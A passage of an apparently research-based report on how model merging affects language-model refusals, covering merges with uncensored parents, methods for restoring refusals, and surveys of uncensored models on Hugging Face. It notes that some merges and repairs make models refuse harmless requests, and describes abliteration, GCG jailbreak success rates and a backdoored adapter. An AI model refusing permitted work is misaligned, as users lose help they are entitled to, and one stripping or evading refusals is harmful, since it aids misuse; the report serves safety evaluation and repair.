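In these experiments, the uncensored model only wrote questions. The less safe parents were specialists whose refusals nobody had deliberately removed. Some may have lost refusals as a side effect of further training. Others may never have had many, because a specialist trained directly from a pretrained model would not have gone through the developer's safety training. Hammoud and colleagues do not trace where each specialist started. The specialists still gave safe answers to between 48% and 80% of the harmful prompts, far more than a model deliberately changed to answer nearly everything would.

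A stronger removal of safeguards might make merges with an uncensored parent much less safe than the ones in the table. Averaging with a related model with intact safeguards might instead undo a compact edit. The experiments with specialists cannot show which is more likely, because those models became less safe while being trained on thousands of examples in medicine or mathematics.

No controlled experiment appears to have merged a release with an uncensored version of it in known proportions and measured how often the merged models comply. One of the few pieces of evidence that come close is *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which examined uncensored models on Hugging Face and counted 744 whose makers had merged one or more uncensored models with others. It reports that these merges "balanced the uncensorship of their base LLMs", which suggests that they fell somewhere between their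 parent models in how uncensored they were. But the makers chose their own recipes and used 14 different methods, so the finding is weak evidence of what a given share of uncensored weights does.

The Gemma merges described earlier also had a parent that hardly ever refused, and the first four merges still refused most harmful requests. However, Choudhary and colleagues had trained that parent to grade prompts, so it presumably answered many harmful requests with a grade, which counts as not refusing but wouldn't help a criminal. The merges also became overcautious. The plain average refused 19% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original Gemma model and none for the grading parent.

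*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Liu and colleagues trained an adapter to misbehave, then combined it with ordinary task adapters without further training. The combination kept both the bad behaviour and the useful skills. But the bad behaviour was a backdoor, meaning that it appears in response to a hidden trigger, whereas an uncensored model answers everybody.

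The missing experiment would be inexpensive, and test sets such as BeaverTails are public. Until someone runs the experiment, any figure for how much of an uncensored parent model's compliance passes to its descendants is extrapolated from weakened models.

### Parents that all refuse

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, August 2026) found that merging usually does little harm when all the parent models still refuse harmful requests. The researchers started with six chat models with trained safeguards, two from the Llama 2 family and one each from Llama 3, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma. They fine-tuned each model separately on five harmless datasets, two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. They then merged each model's five fine-tunes in all ten possible pairs.

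The merged models received requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of plainly harmful requests, and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark judged their answers. The average compliance rate was zero for both Llama 2 models, 1% for Llama 3, 3% for Qwen, and 4% for DeepSeek and Gemma. The fine-tuned models had also complied with almost none of the requests before merging. Each figure is an average over ten merges, so one merge could have complied much more often than the others, though with an average of 4% no merge could have complied with more than 40% of the requests.

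In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in their control merges, which joined two unaltered models from the same family. They also used AdvBench's 520 prompts. The Llama 2 parents gave harmful answers to 3.1% and 8.1% of the prompts, and their merge to 1.9%. The Llama 3 parents gave harmful answers to 1.0% and 1.9%, and their merge to 3.1%. That is only about six more harmful answers than the less safe parent gave. The Mistral parents gave harmful answers far more often (25.0% and 21.9%), and so did their merge (24.0%).

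These experiments differ from the 49.1% merge in almost every part of their design, and the differences are large enough to account for the apparent contradiction between their results.

The choice of parents is probably the most important factor. The fine-tunes in the August 2026 test all came directly from a release with intact safeguards, after one pass through harmless data. Each still refused harmful prompts, so none had much safeguard removal to pass on. The specialists that Hammoud and colleagues used had already failed between a fifth and a half of the harmful prompts. The direction of a parent's weight changes may matter as well as their size. *AsFT* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B stayed safe under fairly large changes along the line between its aligned and unaligned versions, but quickly became unsafe under small changes in directions associated with harmful training. A harmless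 fine-tune can therefore change a lot and still refuse, while a different parent can do damage with smaller changes.

### What counts as a safe model

The prompts also differed. Plainly criminal requests are the easiest to refuse, so a model can score almost perfectly on AdvBench and still give unsafe answers to less obvious questions. Scores varied widely even among versions of the same Mistral chat model. The one Hammoud and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of the BeaverTails prompts, and the one Li and colleagues tested answered 25.0% of the AdvBench prompts. A later version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of the harmful benchmark prompts in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). The versions differ, so the tests don't account for the whole gap. But someone who read only one of these papers before choosing models to merge could take a Mistral release for a safe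 parent or for a nearly uncensored one.

The experiments also used different automated judges. Llama Guard 2 labelled the answers in the 2024 experiments, and the HarmBench classifier labelled them in the August 2026 test. Nobody seems to have run both on the same merges, but judges can disagree widely. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) used two judges to label the same answers from 42 models whose refusals the researchers had removed. Among answers that were not refusals, the HarmBench classifier labelled between 48% and 89% as harmful, depending on the model, while WildGuard, another automated judge, labelled between 16% and 76% as harmful. The same answers from a merge could therefore pass with one judge and fail with another.

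The safety of merged models may be especially hard to judge. According to *AlignMerge* (2025), simple merging can produce models that nominally refuse a harmful request and then describe at length what people typically do in that situation. A check for refusal phrases would pass such an answer, while a check for harmful content might not. Conversely, a garbled answer with no refusal fails the first check but passes the second.

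Finally, Hammoud and colleagues reported the most accurate merge from each search, while Zhe and colleagues averaged over every pair. Selecting for accuracy can favour a larger share of the specialist, and the merge then inherits more of its tendency not to refuse. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the 2024 merges on the AdvBench requests and the 2026 merges on the BeaverTails prompts, with both judges scoring every response. If the 49.1% merge also answered many AdvBench requests, that would rule out the choice of prompts as an explanation.

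### Is the public pretrained model a safety floor?

The experiments described so far merged chat models with other fine-tunes. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* instead merged chat models with pretrained models, which have had no safety training, to reduce overconfidence. Chat training makes models much more confident in their answers without making them more accurate, and mixing some of the pretrained weights back in reduces this effect. Since that might also weaken the safeguards, the study measured nine blends each of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B on two safety tests, including ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which a higher score is safer.

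| Share of the chat model | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (pretrained model) | 43.2 | 60.3 |
| 10% | 43.2 | 59.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 100% (chat model) | 86.4 | 82.8 |

Almost all the losses occurred in blends close to the chat model. Replacing a tenth of the Gemma chat model with pretrained weights removed 28 of the 43 points that chat training had added, and in Qwen the same step removed the whole gain. Blends of two models that have both had safety training seem to change more gradually. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), the success rate of attacks fell slowly as the blend moved from a model with weaker safety training to one with stronger training.

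The paper claims that a blend is never less safe than the pretrained model, which it calls a "Safety Floor". It uses this claim to argue that publishing blends adds no new risk, since anyone can already download the pretrained model.

The paper's scores contradict the claim. All nine Qwen blends scored between 57.8 and 59.3, below the pretrained model's 60.3. The shortfalls are at most 2.5 points, and the blends are too closely related to count as nine independent results. The other test, WMDP, measures hazardous knowledge, so a lower score is safer. All nine Gemma blends scored between 57.2 and 58.8, slightly worse than both the pretrained model (56.2) and the chat model (56.4). A blend can evidently score slightly outside its parents' range on either test.

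Hammoud and colleagues' merges fell much further outside the range of their ingredients' safety scores, by 16 points with three parents and by nearly 9 in the public merge of seven models. The researchers did not score the pretrained models, so it is unclear whether those merges were less safe than a pretrained Mistral. But the results refute the general rule behind the floor argument, that a merge cannot be less safe than its least safe ingredient.

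The argument also ignores ability. A pretrained model continues text and is bad at doing what a user asks. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the pretrained Gemma scored 19.4%, the half-and-half blend 47.5% and the chat model 77.1%. On the hardest problems of a mathematics test, the pretrained model solved 16.3% and the blend 43.0%. The blend's toxicity score was the same as the pretrained model's, but someone with bad intentions would get more help from the blend, even if both refused equally often.

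The point about availability is stronger. A person who wants a model that never refuses can download an uncensored one, and so gains little from a blend with weakened safeguards. But the availability of uncensored models does not protect a user who expects a blend to refuse like the chat model. The paper warns that any blend needs rigorous safety testing before use. ToxiGen and WMDP don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the sweep can't show how quickly refusals disappear as the blend changes.

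### Testing the merge itself

Hammoud and colleagues recommend checking the safety of every parent before merging. This would catch a parent like OpenBioLLM, but it would not have prevented the worst results. All three parents of the 49.1% merge and all seven parents of the public merge would have passed a 60% cutoff. Li and colleagues and *Colluding LoRA* (2026) also found that components that pass safety tests individually can produce an unsafe merge, so the merge itself needs testing.

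Safety results for one merge do not apply to another merge of the same parents. Merging Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH with TIES produced a model that was 76.5% safe with one choice of settings and one that was 49.1% safe with another. Anyone who changes the settings or merges the resulting model with others has to test again.

Song and Zheng recommend combining automated measures, benchmarks and adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to get past a model's refusals. Few studies of merging do all three. *When Skills Meet Safety* notes that researchers have mostly evaluated safety-aware merging methods with fixed lists of prompts, on narrow sets of models or skills. The 96% that Hammoud and colleagues reached with Llama and OpenBioLLM also came from one fixed list of prompts and one judge.

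## Experiments that restore refusals by merging

Averaging an uncensored model with an intact relative shrinks the changes that removed its refusals, so people can also merge models on purpose to restore refusals. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this since 2024, but they tested most of them on weakened models and only one on deliberately uncensored models.

### Blending a fine-tune with its own release

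The simplest repair averages a fine-tune with the release it started from. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tried this on chat models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained each one on four kinds of harmless data (reasoning, doctor–patient dialogues, programming and the use of software tools) and then merged it with its release:

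θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_release + λθ_fine-tune

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fine-tuned model's share of the merge. It scales the weight changes behind the new skill and the accidental loss of refusals equally, so the repair can work only if this scaling weakens the skill less than it reduces the loss.

In tests by Farn and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the compliance rate on AdvBench's harmful requests in every setting. Blending the fine-tuned model with the original release often brought the rate back close to the original's, and the blend did its task as well as the fine-tuned model or better. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining training, helped only slightly. Blending also recovered much of the Llama model's ability to follow detailed instructions, which fine-tuning had damaged. But the tests used only harmless training data and direct requests, not jailbreaks,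 which are prompts written to trick a model out of refusing.

### Blending only the layers that drifted

Blending every layer dilutes useful changes along with harmful ones. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by blending only some layers. For each layer, it subtracts the pretrained model's weights from the release's to find the direction in which the developer's chat and safety training moved that layer. It then measures how well the fine-tune's changes line up with that direction. If they line up poorly, it averages that layer with the same layer of a "safe model". It leaves the other layers unchanged.

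The safe model is an adapter trained on at most 2,500 public examples of harmful prompts with safe answers. SafeMERGE therefore requires training as well as merging, but each release needs only one safe model for any number of fine-tunes, and the merging runs on an ordinary processor.

The table shows the results after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The first number in each cell is the percentage of answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, that Llama Guard 3 judged harmful. The number in brackets is the mathematics score. The fourth column shows Djuhera and colleagues' own run of the full blend that Farn and colleagues proposed.

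| Model | Release | Fine-tune | Full blend with the release | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 (22.7) | 27.8 (27.4) | 9.5 (25.9) | 7.5 (27.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 (73.8) | 28.3 (78.2) | 13.5 (77.1) | 8.8 (78.5) |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 (58.4) | 25.3 (70.1) | 17.4 (69.3) | 8.2 (72.9) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 (54.6) | 22.1 (77.0) | 17.7 (65.7) | 10.1 (78.4) |

The full blend undid at least four fifths of the damage in three of the models. In Qwen-2.5 it undid only about half, and the model lost half of the mathematical skill it had just gained, so blending does not always remove more of the damage than of the skill. SafeMERGE did better on both measures, and three of its four merges gave fewer harmful answers than the original release. Some of the safety of those three merges must therefore come from the safe model's extra training rather than from the release.

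Selecting layers by direction mattered a great deal. When Djuhera and colleagues instead selected them by how much their weights had changed, the Llama-3.1 merge still gave harmful answers 17.4% of the time, and its mathematics score dropped sharply to 42.1. They also tested subtracting the weight changes of a deliberately unsafe model. On Llama-2 fine-tuned for medical questions, this cut harmful answers from 12.5% to 5.8%, but medical accuracy fell from 72.6% to 57.1%, only slightly above the 55.2% the model scored before medical training.

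### Adding safety training to a model that never had it

Some specialist models have no refusals to restore, because their makers trained them directly from a pretrained model. MergeAlign, by Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, gives such a model the safety training of its chat-model cousin:

θ_merged = θ_pretrained + τ_domain + τ_alignment

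The domain vector is the specialist's task vector and the alignment vector is the chat model's task vector, both measured from the pretrained model. The method adds both at full strength. If the pretrained model is available, the merge takes three or four minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

Thakkar and colleagues applied it to a medical and a financial version of Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the chat model. They used 3,021 BeaverTails prompts and 659 red-team prompts, which people had written to provoke harmful answers. The medical model gave safe answers to 67.8% of the BeaverTails prompts and 29.7% of the red-team prompts. After the merge, the figures were 99.7% and 98.3%, about the same as for the chat model. The financial model's figures rose from 79.7% and 53.0% to 99.7% and 97.9%.

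Average scores in each model's own field fell by less than half a point, but some individual scores changed more. The financial model lost seven points on a test of conversational finance questions and gained nine on another test. For comparison, the researchers applied conventional safety training to the whole medical model, which then scored 89.6% on BeaverTails and lost nearly three points of medical accuracy.

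These results look hard to square with those of Hammoud and colleagues, who merged the same Llama chat model with another medical specialist and mostly got between 80% and 93% safe answers unless they tuned the merge for refusals. The specialists and the judges differed, but the arithmetic suggests a further reason. Their two-parent merges started from the chat model, and if a specialist came straight from the pretrained model, its difference from the chat model is τ_domain − τ_alignment. Adding a share λ of that difference to the chat model gives:

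θ_merged = θ_pretrained + λτ_domain + (1 − λ)τ_alignment

Every step towards the specialist therefore removes some of the safety training. MergeAlign measures both parents' changes from the pretrained model and removes none of it. Depending on the method, merging the same two parents can keep all of the safety training or lose half of it.

SLERP between the two whole models also kept less. Its best medical merge gave 92.3% safe answers on the red-team prompts. In Thakkar and colleagues' comparison of different shares, a merge with only 30% of the chat model gave 79.4%, and one with 70% gave 88.5%. The medical model alone scored 29.7% and the chat model 98.8%, so a 30% share of the chat model gave about 70% of the possible improvement. Refusals seem to return well before most of the weight comes from the refusing parent, as one would expect if behaviour depends on a threshold. The toxicity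 scores described earlier showed the opposite pattern, collapsing after a 10% dilution with pretrained weights, but that test did not measure refusals. The evidence is also thin, because the finance scores in the same comparison don't match the paper's main results.

MergeAlign also failed once, on a Qwen-2.5 mathematics model, which became worse at mathematics and less safe. It made a programming model from the same family safer with little loss of skill. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to weight changes, which would explain the lost skill but not the lost safety. They also note that they tested only one aligned parent for the medical and financial merges, and that it scored close to perfect on their safety tests. A chat model with weaker safeguards would have less safety to pass on.

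### Limiting how far a merge can move

Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) present AlignMerge in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*. The method builds a safety limit into the merge itself. It starts from a chat model with trained safeguards and chooses the merged weights by minimising the sum of three penalties. The first grows with the distance from the specialist models, the second grows when the weights move in directions that matter for safety, and the third applies when a safety score falls below a chosen minimum.

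Distances here depend on Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in a weight changes the model's output. In the paper's example with two weights, one has a sensitivity of 9 and the other of 1. Moving the first by one unit therefore counts nine times as much as moving the second, so the merge adopts a specialist's changes mainly in the less sensitive weights. Calculating these sensitivities requires running example texts through the model, which makes AlignMerge more demanding than plain averaging.

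Roy and colleagues merged safety-trained models with specialists in five families, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2. They report better safety scores than TIES, SafeMERGE and MergeAlign, and usefulness at least equal to the best specialist's. Two things weaken the comparison. They credit "MergeAlign" to Hammoud and colleagues and describe it as tuning with synthetic safety data, so they may not have tested the method of Thakkar and colleagues. Their main safety score, the Alignment Quality Index, is also the quantity that the third penalty protects, so some of the improvement follows from the method's design. Their toxicity tests and the ratings by other language models are more independent evidence.

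The index has a more basic limitation for uncensored models. It measures how cleanly safe and unsafe prompts separate inside the model, not how the model answers them. But *Turning the Spell Around* cites earlier research that found models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they refuse it. A model that recognises a harmful request and answers it anyway could therefore get a good score.

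### Copying the release's refusal direction

The most recent method, SPECTRA, transfers one small piece of the release. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, feed harmful and harmless prompts to the release, average its internal activity for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is the refusal direction, r₁. They then run harmful prompts through the weakened fine-tune and find the few directions in which a chosen layer responds most strongly. Finally they edit that layer's weights W:

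W′ = W + α r₁ r₁ᵀ Π W

The matrix Π keeps only the part of the layer's output in those few directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. An input that produces the harmful kind of activity gets an extra push towards refusal, while a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, should get almost none.

They tested five public fine-tunes of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 chat models. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after the edit. GCG is an automated jailbreak attack. The last column gives results for harmful requests from each model's own field.

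| Fine-tune | Direct requests (AdvBench) | GCG attack | Requests from its own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

The gains were large for Gemma and uneven for Llama. Knowledge of the specialist fields barely changed. The biggest loss on general tests was five points, which the Gemma finance model lost on one reading test. The researchers did have to find a suitable strength for each model.

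In a side experiment, before adding the restriction to a few directions, they compared the release's refusal direction with the medical fine-tune's own. Injecting the release's direction cut the success rate of the GCG attack from 31% to 4%, while injecting the fine-tune's own direction cut it only to 25%. They traced the fine-tune's weaker refusals mostly to earlier layers, which no longer delivered the signal that the edited layer relied on. Since the release's direction still worked in its descendant, harmless training seems to have left much of the refusal mechanism in place and weakened the signal it receives.

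Chhabra and colleagues also gave every repaired model 1,000 harmless instructions and counted how many more it refused than before, which the SafeMERGE paper did not measure. SPECTRA raised the refusal rate by 0.2 percentage points on average, and SafeMERGE raised it by 15. Djuhera and colleagues had found almost no loss of usefulness, but they tested mathematics, medicine, general knowledge and instruction-following, and a model can do well on these while still refusing harmless requests. The 15-point figure comes from a competitor's run of SafeMERGE, perhaps with less careful settings than its inventors would have used, so the true increase may be smaller.

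### Models that someone uncensored on purpose

The methods described so far were tested on models that had lost their refusals by accident or never had any. *Turning the Spell Around* includes a test of its method, ROSI, on four deliberately uncensored models with between 1 and 24 billion weights. ROSI is a weight edit similar to SPECTRA and needs no intact parent. The uncensored models refused too little for the researchers to measure a refusal direction, so they added an instruction to reject harmful requests, measured the direction with the instruction in place, wrote that direction into the weights and then removed the instruction.

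Afterwards the smallest model handled 46% of 550 harmful requests safely, up from 23.5%. The other three improved from 50% to 86%, from 64.4% to 92% and from 65.8% to 100%. All four still answered practically all harmless requests. When the researchers skipped the temporary instruction, three of the four models became less safe than before the edit.

The paper describes the model that reached 100% as fully re-aligned, but its own data contradict this. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, that model still gave harmful answers to 47.2% of the prompts, down from 54.7% before the edit, and one family of jailbreaks worked 82.3% of the time. The edit restored some refusals, so deliberate uncensoring had not erased the ability to refuse, but the models still behaved much worse than a good release.

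How well merging would repair an uncensored model can so far only be estimated by arithmetic. Blending the model with its original release leaves a share λ of the removal, and if the threshold account is right, a modest share of the release might be enough to restore refusals. MergeAlign is less promising. If a is the developer's chat and safety training and r is the removal, an uncensored version of the release equals θ_pretrained + a + r, and adding the alignment vector gives θ_pretrained + 2a + r. The full removal remains, so the result depends on whether adding the safety training a second time outweighs it without damaging the model.

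A bigger obstacle is that somebody has to want the refusals back. The intact parent is usually a free download, so repair can help someone who merges a medical model into a chatbot and doesn't realise that the chatbot has become less safe. Someone who wants an uncensored model will leave the intact parent out of the merge, and could remove the refusals again if a parent had been repaired. Repair also doesn't change the weakened copies that other people have already downloaded. It might still affect later models, since anyone who builds on the repaired version starts with a model that refuses more.

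### Making a check or repair the default

People who merge models carelessly are the least likely to look for a repair tool. SafeMERGE, for example, is separate code that a user has to find and run. Blending all of a merged model's weights with those of the original release requires only the averaging that MergeKit already offers, so a merging tool could suggest this step, or do it automatically, whenever a merged model refuses much less than the release it came from.

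The tool would first have to test whether the merged model refuses harmful requests. A laptop can merge models quickly, but generating answers to several hundred prompts and judging them with a second model takes much longer. A hub such as Hugging Face is better placed to run the test, because merges made through Arcee's web form already run on Hugging Face's graphics hardware. The form could test each merge before uploading it and put the result on the model card. This would leave the decision to the uploader and warn anyone considering the model as a parent for another merge.

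A short public list of prompts would not be enough for such a check. The medical Llama 2 fine-tune in the SPECTRA experiment would have passed, because it refused all 100 direct AdvBench requests, yet it answered more than a quarter of the harmful medical requests.

Automatic repair raises harder problems. The tool must identify which release to blend in, and MergeAlign and SafeMERGE also need the matching pretrained model. If a parent's model card is missing or wrong, the tool may select a model without the same ancestor, and averaging the two could ruin the merge. A repair that made models refuse many more harmless requests would also annoy the people it was meant to help, and people already cite over-refusal as a reason for choosing uncensored models. Users could switch the repair off, and MergeKit's open-source licence would allow anyone to publish a version without it.

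## Surveys of uncensored models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face publishes download counts and uploaders' model cards for the models it hosts. Two surveys from 2025 used these records to count uncensored models, and both tested a small sample of them. Their counts indicate roughly how many uncensored models are available as parents for merging, and one survey also counted merges.

### A search by keyword

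In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or model cards contained words that suggest missing safeguards, including "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unsafe", "roleplay" and forms of "abliterated". Abliteration is the common name for editing a model's weights to suppress the refusal direction. After dropping duplicates and models that do not generate text, Sokhansanj had 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, as of 9 September 2025. A repository holds the files of one model, sometimes in several versions. Hugging Face had more than 2 million models of all kinds at the time.

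These repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads, with no count available for 837 of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 38.4 million by itself. These figures don't measure the number of users, because the site counts another download when someone moves to a different computer or rents a new cloud machine, and it can't count copies that people get elsewhere.

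The top 20 accounts received 85.8% of the downloads, and the top five received 60.6%. The paper's abstract attributes roughly 60% to the top 5% of accounts, but that would be about 65 accounts, which must hold at least as much as the top 20. The largest account had 1,593 repositories and about a fifth of all downloads. Sokhansanj describes several of the busiest accounts as individuals who convert models in bulk. They mostly repackage other people's models in compressed formats, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a home computer. GGUF, the most popular of these formats, appeared in 53.5% of the repositories. The survey therefore counts many copies of the same models, and the number of distinct uncensored models is well below 8,608.

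The download figures are not all consistent. The paper reports over 9.2 million downloads for the largest account, and all seven of that account's models in the paper's test sample were compressed copies. Yet it attributes only 10.1% of tracked downloads, or about 4.4 million, to all compressed models. The paper infers how a model is stored from its labels, which may explain some of the mismatch. A two-page notice by Sokhansanj (2026), also titled *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, appeared in the same journal on 14 January 2026 and is apparently a correction. Drexel University's library record of the notice does not describe any changes, so some of the figures from October 2025 may be out of date.

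### Tests of twenty models

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models and five unmodified releases on 50 requests, which the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 drafted and he edited. He avoided well-known test sets because people who uncensor models may have used them for training. Nearly all the requests were direct questions, such as how to make methamphetamine or how to write a phishing script aimed at elderly people, with no tricks to get around safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the models complied, and it agreed with Sokhansanj on 99.7% of the 300 answers he also judged by hand.

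The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Both figures include partial compliance and count nonsensical answers as refusals. Model size made no consistent difference to compliance. For requests in the paper's "harmful instructions" category, average compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

The figure for unmodified models depends heavily on what the paper counts as unsafe. More than a quarter of the requests test compliance with Chinese rules, and one asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Few people outside China would call writing that poem a safety failure. One unmodified model, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained further, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. The paper also compares the modified and unmodified models as groups, rather than each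 modified model with its original release, because the modified models came from more families than the five unmodified ones covered.

A larger problem is that the 20 models do not represent the 8,608. Sokhansanj sorted candidates by family, favoured large and recent models, and kept those that seemed to have been changed on purpose. The names of 18 of the 20 contain "abliterated" or "uncensored". The average of 80.0% therefore mainly describes models labelled as lacking refusals, and is weak evidence about those that matched only a word such as "roleplay". A model for interactive fiction may still have all its refusals, or may have lost some as a side effect of training on stories. The models' names give sizes from 14 to 70 billion parameters, so the sample seems to leave out the most common size in the survey, about 8 billion.

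The search also misses models because, as Sokhansanj acknowledges, uploaders may use other words. This matters most for merges, since someone who blends an uncensored model with several ordinary ones may describe the result as good at writing or programming and never mention refusals. The survey would not include that merge, however rarely it refused requests.

### The most compliant model

The most compliant of the 20 models in the survey was a merge that complied with nearly every request. One of its parents, an uncensored model with 24 billion parameters, was also in the sample and refused more often. Sokhansanj takes this as a sign that merging can make uncensored models even less safe.

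The comparison can't show that merging caused the difference. The merge had at least one other parent, which the survey did not test. If that parent complied with everything, an ordinary average could land above the 24-billion model without any unusual effect from merging. According to the paper's discussion, the top model was also based on abliteration, so someone had suppressed refusals at some point in its ancestry, which may account for the whole gap.

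Chance may also have contributed. With 50 requests, each answer is worth two percentage points, and the models' wording was partly random, so a second run could have moved either score by a few points. Sokhansanj also noticed the pair because one of the two models ranked first. A merge that refused more than its uncensored parent would have ranked somewhere in the middle and drawn no comment.

The interpretation is plausible, since Hammoud and colleagues produced merges that gave unsafe answers more often than any of their parent models. Finding out whether that happened in this case would require testing every parent, repeating the merge without the abliteration, and running each model several times.

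### Finding uncensored models through their relatives

*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the study of uncensored models in cybercrime, used the connections between models to find uncensored ones that aren't labeled as such on their model cards. The researchers collected 17,104 language models and 1,309 training datasets from Hugging Face, then linked each model in a network to the models and datasets it came from, including the parents of each merge.

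The researchers labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as having trained safeguards, based on the models' descriptions, and trained a neural network to label the rest. The network uses a model's own description and those of its neighbours. If a card doesn't mention refusals but lists an uncensored parent and a dataset full of toxic answers, the model is probably uncensored too. On labelled models held back from training, the network was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a simple keyword search.

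The labels came from what uploaders wrote, so those percentages don't show how well the network's classifications match the models' behaviour. The researchers therefore also sent 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models. The 84 that the network had classified as uncensored complied with 69.3% of the requests, and the 22 with safeguards complied with 23.1%. A response counted as compliance if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases.

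Many of the models that the network wrongly labelled as uncensored had descriptions warning of unpredictable output, and a keyword search for "unsafe" could easily make the same mistake. The network also labelled uncensored models as ordinary when they had more links to ordinary relatives than to uncensored ones. A merge of one uncensored model with five ordinary ones would fit that pattern, and the network might pass it as safe without anyone having tested it.

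The network was also limited to the models the researchers had gathered. About nine in ten came from a search for 15 words such as "uncensored" and "lewd", and most of the others from searches for the names of well-known models. Relationships between models made the labels more accurate, but the study still found few models that use none of those words. The researchers describe their total as a lower bound and note that some uploaders hide or misstate a model's origins.

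The study counted 11,598 uncensored models as of 1 July 2025. This is more than Sokhansanj's figure, partly because the study defines the term more broadly, including any model without proper safeguards, even one that nobody altered. The most downloaded "uncensored" model on its list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary pretrained release from the French company Mistral with nearly 20 million downloads. Two of Mistral's chat models and two early text generators come next. Together these five account for 61 million downloads, about a third of the roughly 179 million implied by the study's average of 15,461 per model. The study's download total therefore doesn't measure demand for models whose refusals someone removed. Sokhansanj's 43.1 million is a closer measure, although it also includes role-play models that may refuse normally.

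### The share of merges

Sokhansanj's software looked for labels that identify merges, but the paper doesn't give a count of merges. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts 744, which is 6.4% of the uncensored models it found. The table shows how uploaders said they had made the models. The last two columns use the 55 harmful requests to compare samples of models made by each method with the models they came from.

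| Method | Models found | Parents' compliance rate | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on uncensored data | 1,620 | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 548 | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 744 | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 8,647 | 71.9% | 68.1% |

The 6.4% figure understates how common merging is, because three quarters of the models are compressed copies, and a compressed copy of a merge counts as compression. Merges account for about a quarter of the models made by the other three methods. Nobody has reported how many of the 8,647 compressed copies were made from merges, so the share of all files that descend from a merge is unknown.

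Of the 583 merges whose uploaders named a tool, 538 used MergeKit. SLERP was the most common method, and 21 merges combined several methods. One of these joined six models, two of them uncensored, in three steps to make a model for role play and storytelling.

Training and abliteration turned models that usually refused into models that usually complied, while merging mostly passed on the parents' existing behavior. The parents already complied with 62.5% of the requests, and merging raised the average by three points. The sample included only about a dozen merges, so the increase could be chance. With parents this compliant, the test also can't show what happens when an uncensored model is merged with one whose safeguards are intact. Both parents of a typical merge in the sample may have been uncensored, in which case averaging them would have preserved much of what they share.

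The study gives figures for one merge and both of its parents. The parents answered 47 and 26 of the 55 requests, and the merge answered 32, a little below the midpoint of 36.5. The merge was less compliant than its less censored parent, the reverse of what Sokhansanj found.

GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the same merge's answers 4.65 out of 5 on average, close to the 4.69 for its more uncensored parent and above the 3.83 for the other. If that average covers every answer, it conflicts with the refusal count, because 23 real refusals scoring 1 each would limit the average to about 3.3. Perhaps the merge sometimes wrote a standard disclaimer and then answered anyway, and the phrase matching counted those harmful answers as refusals. The count of 32 compliant answers would then be too low, and the merge may have complied almost as often as its more uncensored parent.

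### Fine-tunes that do not mention refusals

A merge can also pick up weakened safeguards from parent models that aren't labeled uncensored. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested such models before trying to repair them with a small adapter. They compared 12 public descendants of two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with the originals on 15 public tests. Safety scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean fewer harmful answers.

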